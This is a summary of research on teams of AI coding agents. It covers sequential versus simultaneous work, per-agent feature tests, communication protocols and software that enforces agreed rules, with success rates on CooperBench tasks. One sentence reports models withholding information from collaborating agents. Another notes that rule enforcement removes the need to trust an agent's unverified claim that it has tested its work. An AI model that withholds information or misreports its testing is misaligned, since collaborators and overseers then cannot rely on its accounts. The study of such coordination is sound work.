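In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), GPT-5.5 agents worked in sequence, with the second starting from the first one's finished code. The second agent often broke the first one's feature without noticing. The researchers therefore had each agent write a small test of its own feature, which the next agent had to keep passing. On a set of 14 tasks where this kind of damage was common, successes rose from 5 to 8. With the tests, successes fell by one on each of two other sets, so the total over all 38 tasks rose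 only from 19 to 20.

This remedy is targeted, and the evidence comes from a single run. An extra agent that reviewed the finished work did no better overall, fixing two of 20 tasks and breaking two.

Working in sequence may be a more dependable improvement, at least when the parts are closely linked. The first agent has already finished, so the second doesn't need to predict what it will do. On the same 14 tasks, agents working in sequence without tests passed five, while agents working simultaneously passed two, or three with tests and a repair step. But one agent working alone also passed five. CooperBench also found seven cases in 28 simultaneous tasks in which a team broke a feature that one agent had got right, and none in 28 sequential tasks. If the parts are separate enough, agents can finish about twice as fast by working at the same time.

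In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, explicit communication protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill to cooperate. Models that withheld information responded better to small rewards for sharing it.

Du and colleagues tested whether enforcing an agreement works better than only writing it down. In their system, agents propose and approve rules, which the software then applies. One rule covers changes to an interface, the part of the code that other parts rely on. An agent that changes an interface must check it against the written specification and supply up-to-date test results before the change can go in. The software can block a change that breaks the rule, so nobody has to trust a message saying "I've tested it".

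With Claude Opus 4.6, teams fully met 22% of the requirements when the software enforced their rules and 15% when the rules were only text. New agents running GPT-5.6 Terra passed 25% of tests with no rules, 35% with earlier teams' rules as text and 41% when the software enforced those rules. The advantage of enforcement over text was less certain for these agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6 points.

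On the 47 *CooperBench* tasks, two Claude Opus 4.6 agents using the whole system passed 28, compared with 13 for an ordinary pair and 26 for one agent. The gain over the ordinary pair is large, but the system changes much more than the rules, and the two-task gain over a single agent could easily be chance. The system also passed 79% of the sound tasks, compared with 74% for GPT-5.5 teams with a lead, but the two were about level before the researchers excluded the tasks that the audit found faulty. In the main experiment, a team with rules used about 70% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, than an otherwise similar team without them.
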